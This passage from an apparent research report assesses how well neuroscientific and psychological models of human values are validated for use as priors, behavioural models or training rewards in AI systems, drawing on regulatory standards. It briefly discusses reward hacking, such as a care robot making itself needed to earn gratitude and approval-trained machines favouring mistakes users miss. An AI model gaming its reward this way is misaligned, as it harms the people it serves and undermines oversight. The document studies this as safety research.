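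If people rank options separately by each standard and then count wins, their choices can go round in circles. Suppose the university ranks three candidates from best to worst:

- Research: A, B, C
- Teaching: B, C, A
- Administration: C, A, B

A beats B on two of the three standards, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Walasek and Brown connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, best known as a result about voting, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. However, genuine cycles seem to be rare for simple goods, as Yu and colleagues found with artworks and chocolate bars.

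Incomparable values are more plausible in major decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equal, an extra $100 a year for moving would be enough to make the person move. It probably wouldn't be, which suggests that the person cannot rank the two options. A machine that scored them as equal on one scale would score moving higher once the $100 was added.

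The evidence for a common value signal in the vmPFC does not rule this out. People eventually have to choose, and the brain might construct a comparison just for that choice. A machine could keep separate scores for different values and ask the person to decide when those values conflict. It would then have to ask more questions, which would be tiresome for routine purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale is reasonable for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

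### Whose values count

A model can describe the average person accurately without describing any actual person. If half a town loves its park and the other half would equally love to replace it with a car park, the average resident is indifferent. Byrnes suspects that nearly everyone has the same kinds of innate drive but that their strengths vary a lot, so some people feel more compassion or a stronger desire for revenge than others. If so, researchers could validate a list of drives and still be wrong about how most individuals would resolve a moral conflict.

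Better measurement could correct the descriptions, but it could not determine how much each person's values should count. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of adding preferences together. Suppose that everyone, including the machine, satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice and has the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

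U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose a new road is worth 10 to Ann and −6 to Bob. With equal weights the total is 4, so the machine builds the road. If Bob's weight is doubled, the total is −2, so it does not. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of becoming anyone, but that is a moral argument that no brain scan could confirm. A scan would not even show that one unit on Ann's scale equals one unit on Bob's.

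Companies already make such choices when they pool ratings from many people to train a language model. If most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, the reward model may score it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, or letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work. Surveys can measure how many people object and how strongly, but someone still has to decide when a minority's objection should prevail.

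### What evidence could still help

A useful test would be to show people a model's account of what they value and why, and ask whether they accept it. People readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves, so researchers should mix in accounts of other people without saying which is which. They should also repeat the test some weeks later. If a smoker accepts a description of someone who wants cigarettes but wishes they didn't, and does so both times, the model has captured something that a correct prediction of their next purchase would not show.

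Some of the other disagreements are testable. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same moral arguments in different orders and see whether their views converge. They could slightly improve one option in a hard choice and see whether the choice becomes easy. They could offer gamblers a way to block betting sites, then compare the urges and pleasure reported by those who use it and those who don't. Paying for the block is better evidence that a gambler rejects the urge than merely saying so.

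A machine could talk people into accepting its account of their values, so researchers should collect people's answers both before and after they use it. People may also reject an accurate account because it is embarrassing. If a man denies that status matters to him but keeps choosing it over his friends, the model may have wrongly classified an urge as a value, or he may be deceiving himself. Guilt about those choices would suggest that the model is wrong, while excuses would fit either explanation.

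## How much validation each use requires

Whether a model of human values is "sufficiently validated", in Sarma and colleagues' phrase, depends on what it will be used for. If a smoker twice accepts a model's account of what he values, that is decent evidence for using the model in an app that reminds him of his plan to quit, but not for using it in a machine that chooses his medicines.

Engineers and drug regulators have the same problem with computer models, and their rules are a useful starting point.

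### How engineers and regulators set the bar

Makers of medical devices sometimes replace physical tests with simulations, for instance to check that a metal implant will not crack. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard for judging these simulations, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40, 2018). The standard calls for more evidence for a model the more a decision relies on it and the more harm a wrong decision would do.

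The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this idea to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, which is the model's specific role in answering it. It then rates the model's influence (how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. These two ratings determine the model risk, and riskier uses must meet stricter criteria.

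In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the AI's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. The system therefore needs less validation than it would without those measurements, even though its accuracy is the same.

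Risk also determines how strict each test should be. In an FDA webinar (2024) about similar guidance for devices, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan gave the example of checking a simulation against physical samples. A company could use one sample, several, or enough for a proper statistical analysis, and a medium risk would justify using several. The guidance sets no general pass mark, so companies have to set one for each case.

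These are the current versions of the main documents:

- V&V 40 dates from 2018 and is still the latest edition. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) adds a worked example about a part of a knee implant.
- FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final. It covers models built from physical or biological principles, not machine learning.
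- The FDA's 2025 guidance on AI models for drug decisions is still a draft.
- EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency, is the European text of an international agreement that covers many kinds of model, including machine learning. It took effect in the EU on 23 July 2026. The FDA issued the same guideline in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

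The FDA's guidance is advisory, and none of these documents concerns machines that learn human values. But two of M15's recommendations would carry over well: that companies assess a model separately for each question it will help answer, and that they write down the criteria for success before running the analysis. Under the first, a model that passed as a starting guess about people's values would need a new assessment before anyone used it as a reward.

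Unlike an engineer, who can load a real implant until it cracks and compare the result with the simulation, someone testing a model of human values cannot look up a person's true values to check the model.

### Validation as an argument

Educational testing has the same difficulty, since nobody can look up a student's true ability either. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane proposed validating a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than the test itself. Researchers write out the reasoning that leads from a person's answers to a decision, then check each step. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists the four steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

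Donoso's proposal to train language models partly on a signal from the vmPFC would need an argument like this:

1. Scoring: the number from the scan reflects the person's response to this option, and not a quirk of the analysis.
2. Generalisation: the person would get a similar number on another day, for other options of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: a signal that tracks value for snacks and small gambles also does so for advice about a job or a marriage.
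4. Decision: training a language model to raise the number gives people better answers.

Most of the research on the value signal concerns the first two steps. It cannot make up for missing evidence on the other two, because in Kane's view an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Kane also points out that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. Even a perfect measure of value could be a bad training reward if training on it had harmful consequences. Neuroscientists, meanwhile, could go on using the signal in research even if it turned out to be useless for training AI.

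Reynolds (2026) adds in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that well-supported steps in an argument may not connect. The conclusion of one study has to match the starting point of the next in what the researchers measured, in whom, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. The case for rewards based on dopamine has a gap of this kind, which better recordings from mice would not close. The most detailed recordings come from mice and other animals working for juice or sugar water, while the proposal is about people who care about money, friendship and fairness.

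No regulator has set validation standards for the three ways a learning machine could use a model of human values. The standards proposed below are judgements based on what happens in each use when the model is wrong.

### A starting guess

Suppose a care robot is learning how often an elderly man wants help getting dressed. A psychological model says 70% of mornings, but the truth is 30%. The robot gives the model's guess as much weight as 20 mornings of its own observations, which is like having already seen him accept help on 14 mornings and refuse it on 6. Its estimate is then:

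(14 + mornings he accepts) / (20 + mornings observed)

If he accepts at his true rate, he will say yes on 3 of the first 10 mornings, and the estimate will be 17/30, or 57%. After 100 mornings it will be 44/120, or 37%. A robot that began with a flat prior, which treats every percentage as equally likely, would be at 33% after 10 mornings and 30% after 100. The data do correct the wrong guess, but the robot that started with it needs 140 mornings to get within 5 percentage points of the true rate.

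A good starting guess helps because early data are noisy. Ten mornings might easily include one yes or five. After ten mornings, the robot's typical error is about 13 percentage points with the flat prior, but would be about 5 if the model's guess were exactly right. With the same weight of 20 mornings, a guess beats the flat prior at this stage if it is within about 17 points of the truth.

The robot can also give the model less weight. If the 70% guess counted as only 4 mornings of evidence, the estimate would be 41% after 10 mornings and 32% after 100. But if the robot gave zero probability to every figure below 50%, its estimate could never fall below 50%, however often the man refused.

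A model used as a starting guess should therefore meet these requirements:

- Its main findings replicate among people like those the machine will serve. Effects can be smaller than first reported if the machine gives the model less weight to allow for this.
- Its measurements are stable for groups. They do not have to be stable for individuals, because the machine will learn about the individual.
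- It predicts new people's choices better than the guess the machine would otherwise start with, which today probably comes from a language model.
- It excludes nothing that could be true.

Agreement across methods matters less when a model supplies only a starting guess, because later observations can expose a mislabelled measure. This assumes that early mistakes are reversible. Unwanted help for ten mornings is a nuisance, but a machine that decides whether to resuscitate a patient gets no later observation to correct its guess. For that decision, the guess needs much stronger evidence, or the machine should ask instead of relying on it.

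### A behavioural model

The man might sometimes accept help he does not want because refusing seems rude. Suppose he wants help on 30% of mornings and accepts it on half of the others, so that he accepts on 65% overall. A robot that takes his answers at face value will conclude that he wants help on 65% of mornings, and ten thousand more mornings of data will only make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

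A robot that allows for politeness can do better. If w is the share of mornings on which he wants help, and q is the share of unwanted offers he accepts, then:

share of offers accepted = w + q(1 − w)

When 65% of offers are accepted, the robot infers the correct w of 30% if it assumes that q is 0.5. If it assumes 0.4, it infers 42%, and if it assumes 0.6, it infers 12.5%. The robot could not tell which value of q is right by observing more mornings.

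How much this matters depends on the context of use. If the robot only has to decide whether to offer help by default, it is enough to know that he is polite, because all three estimates mean that he usually wants to dress himself. If the robot is deciding how many hours of paid care to book, the difference between 12.5% and 42% is large, so it needs a good measurement of how polite he is.

M15 recommends checking how far a model's results depend on its assumptions, and this check should be compulsory for behavioural models. A designer would vary the strength of each bias across its plausible range and see whether the machine's decision changed. If the decision stayed the same, a finding that replicates in direction but not in size would be good enough. If the decision changed, the designer would need a stable measurement of the bias in the people and setting concerned. Psychologists' measures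 of loss aversion meet that standard for small gambles but not for pensions.

Accurate predictions are necessary but not sufficient, because the polite man would give the same answers as a man who wants help on 65% of mornings. A behavioural model should also pass a test where researchers know the correct answer. They could pay volunteers to pursue a secret goal under conditions that cause the bias, then check whether the machine can infer the goal. In the dressing example, actors could be told when to want help and asked to avoid offending the robot's owner. Goals assigned by an experimenter differ from a person's own values, so passing would be weaker evidence that the model works for decisions about family or health.

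### A source of training rewards

If the robot were rewarded for signs of the man's gratitude, it might learn to lay out shirts with fiddly buttons so that he needed help more often. Training reinforces any action that raises the reward, including actions the designers didn't mean to reward.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide when a machine picks the answers its reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of possible answers correctly but gives its highest score to the other 1%, which are harmful. A machine that picks an answer at random gives a harmful one 1% of the time. If it generates 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it gives a harmful answer about 10% of the time. With 100 answers the figure is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

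*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models that misjudged the best answers with ones that misjudged the worst. Errors about the best answers did little harm under light optimisation, but results collapsed as optimisation increased. A reward model that could tell good answers apart was enough to guide training. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots. The reward model judged videos and was good overall at telling success from failure, but training against it could increase attempts on the wrong object as well as successful attempts.

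Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount still ranks all the answers correctly. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training selects. Some errors only slow learning. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a middling reward for a bad answer can make training stall near that answer even if a better one scores higher.

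Researchers have estimated how much optimisation a reward model can support. In earlier experiments with language models, true quality rose at first and then levelled off or fell as training continued. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement. Leaving out a factor for how well ratings carry over between prompts, it is roughly:

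largest gain in true quality ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is how far training moves the language model from its starting point (measured by KL divergence), and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Raising M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so it doubles the safe amount of optimisation and raises the possible gain by about 41%. A formula of this form closely fitted experiments in which a large reward model made the comparisons in place of people, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of them.

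In the theory, ratings reflect true quality apart from random noise, which is optimistic for a neuropsychological reward. A brain signal that tracks excitement instead of value has a systematic error, which more recordings would not reduce.

A model that supplies rewards should therefore pass every test with the people and in the setting where the machine will work. Its measurements should be stable for individuals if the machine serves individuals. Researchers should know what the signal responds to from experiments that change it, not only from correlations. People should also endorse the wants that the model rewards. Designers should test the reward both before and after optimisation. They would train the machine in stages, have people judge its behaviour at each stage without seeing the reward, and stop when those people no longer saw improvement.

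The validation required also depends on the stakes. A brain signal could be an acceptable reward for a robot that picks up cubes, because anyone can see whether the robot has the cube. With a powerful machine that has a broad goal, people might not notice the errors in time, so failing any one of these tests should rule the model out.

### What can lower the bar

The FDA's draft lists five options for a model that isn't validated well enough for its use. The company can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test or train the model more thoroughly, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. Designers of value learners have similar options.

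Wide uncertainty helps most when the model is a starting guess, because the machine gives the model less weight and so learns faster. For a behavioural model, wide uncertainty means keeping the whole range from 12.5% to 42% and acting only when the decision would be the same for every figure in the range. For rewards, designers can train several reward models and use a cautious combination of their scores. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduced the harm from too much optimisation. But if all the reward models learned from the same brain signal, they might all make the same mistake.

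A machine that defers to people needs less validation only to the extent that those people catch its mistakes. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of its decisions and asks a user to approve every decision. If the user catches four mistakes in five, 2% of decisions go wrong, but if the user is tired and catches only one in five, 8% do. The FDA therefore recommends testing the person and the AI as a team. If the machine is trained to maximise approval, designers should repeat this test after training, because training may favour the mistakes that users miss.

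Limited scope reduces the harm from a wrong decision and makes validation easier, because researchers have fewer situations to test. Keeping the value model separate from the rest of the machine also helps. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that when goals may change, designers should usually train a system to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. For example, a machine might predict the chance that a message will upset its user. If failing to warn the user about an upsetting message is nine times as bad as warning needlessly, the machine should warn whenever the chance is above 10%. If the user decides that the two errors are equally bad, the threshold moves to 50%, and nobody has to retrain the machine. Gans accepts that building preferences into the training can be better when people would struggle to apply them correctly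 afterwards.

### How the candidates do

The table shows how five candidate models do on the tests. The reasons come from the evidence in earlier sections, but all the verdicts are judgements made for this report, not published findings.

| Candidate | Replication | Stable measurement | Prediction | Agreement across methods | Fit with what people endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC value signal | Pass: it recurs in large reviews and a preregistered study | Doubtful: brain responses in fMRI tasks are usually unstable for individuals | Partial: nearby activity predicts people's small purchases | Partial: salience explains it poorly, but goals and confidence may contribute | Unknown: studies compare it with choices, not with what people approve of |
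| Dopamine prediction errors | Probable pass: several kinds of animal experiment support them | Weak: in people, the response shifts as they learn | Partial: dopamine helps to explain what mice do next | Partial: rival theories explain some of the same recordings | Fail: dopamine can drive urges that people reject |
| Panksepp's seven drives | Mixed: attack circuits are well supported, but oxytocin does not raise trust in general | Not yet testable: the list has no weights to measure | Not yet testable: without weights, it gives no numerical predictions | Disputed: animal stimulation supports it more than human scans do | Weak: nothing in the list separates a value from an urge |
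| Prospect theory | Pass: 94% of the original results recurred across 19 countries | Pass for small gambles: estimates of loss aversion are reliable | Partial: models that allow for context predict new gambles better | Weak: gambles and questionnaires about risk agree poorly | Unclear: a dislike of losses could be a value or a mistake |
| Values questionnaires | Partial: data from 20 countries supported seven values, not ten | Pass within a country, partial between countries | Weak: personal profiles barely improved predictions of laboratory choices | Unclear: risk questionnaires agree poorly with tasks, and values may differ | Partial: people describe their own principles, but may flatter themselves |

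Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Someone who needs only rough forecasts could reasonably say that prospect theory passes on prediction, since it captures the main patterns in how people gamble. The verdict that dopamine fails on endorsement is more secure, because it rests on evidence from patients whose medicines gave them new urges.

What each verdict implies also depends on how the model is used. Dopamine fails on endorsement, which rules it out as a reward for a powerful machine, but a researcher could still use it to choose between two behavioural models of how people learn. Prospect theory is good enough for interpreting small bets if the machine allows for a range of loss aversion. The seven drives could suggest what a machine should ask about first, though a language model could probably suggest the same questions.

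### Whether machines should wait

Machines that learn from people need a model of human behaviour, and they will use a cruder one if researchers hold back a better one. Most companies' reward models assume that every rater is equally reliable, and nobody validated that assumption to the standards above before using it. Demanding validation first therefore keeps the cruder models in use and delays the safer learning that Sarma and colleagues expect from a better starting point.

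For low-stakes uses, a new model should have to beat the one already in use, on the same data and tests, rather than meet an ideal. The usual assumption about raters' mistakes did badly in such a comparison when Horter and colleagues trained a language model on deliberately biased ratings. A better account of those mistakes could be worth using even while it is far from complete.

But the comparison has to include the worst cases as well as the average, since a more detailed model can be wrong in more ways. When a mistake could be severe, beating a bad model is not enough, because the designer could also use neither model and leave the decision to a person. Researchers can start gathering evidence now, with little risk, by running the new model in the background, recording what it would have recommended, and comparing this with what people later said they wanted.

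### The authority of a scientific label

A weak model could also do harm because people trust it too much. If a machine tells someone that their brain activity shows what they really want, they may doubt their own judgement, even if the signal is unreliable.

Reynolds describes a similar problem with AI products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. When researchers tested such tools, they found invented material in more than 17% of queries. The companies had treated how they built the tools as evidence of how well the tools worked. Calling a model "based on neuroscience" also describes how someone built it, and isn't evidence of how well it works.

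Evidence that validates a model for one use can wrongly seem to validate it for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a system that detected an eye disease from photographs about as accurately as a comparison with specialists' gradings could show. That was good evidence that the system could recognise the disease, but using it to decide which patients to refer or treat required further validation in the clinic. A model of values that predicts small purchases would need at least as much further validation before it was used to give career advice.

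Designers could respond to this problem by stating the context of use wherever the machine relies on the model, listing the tests the model has not passed, and making its conclusions easy to overrule. Withholding useful models would be excessive. To test whether these measures are enough, researchers could give people the same wrong recommendation with and without a mention of brain science, and count how many overrule it in each case.
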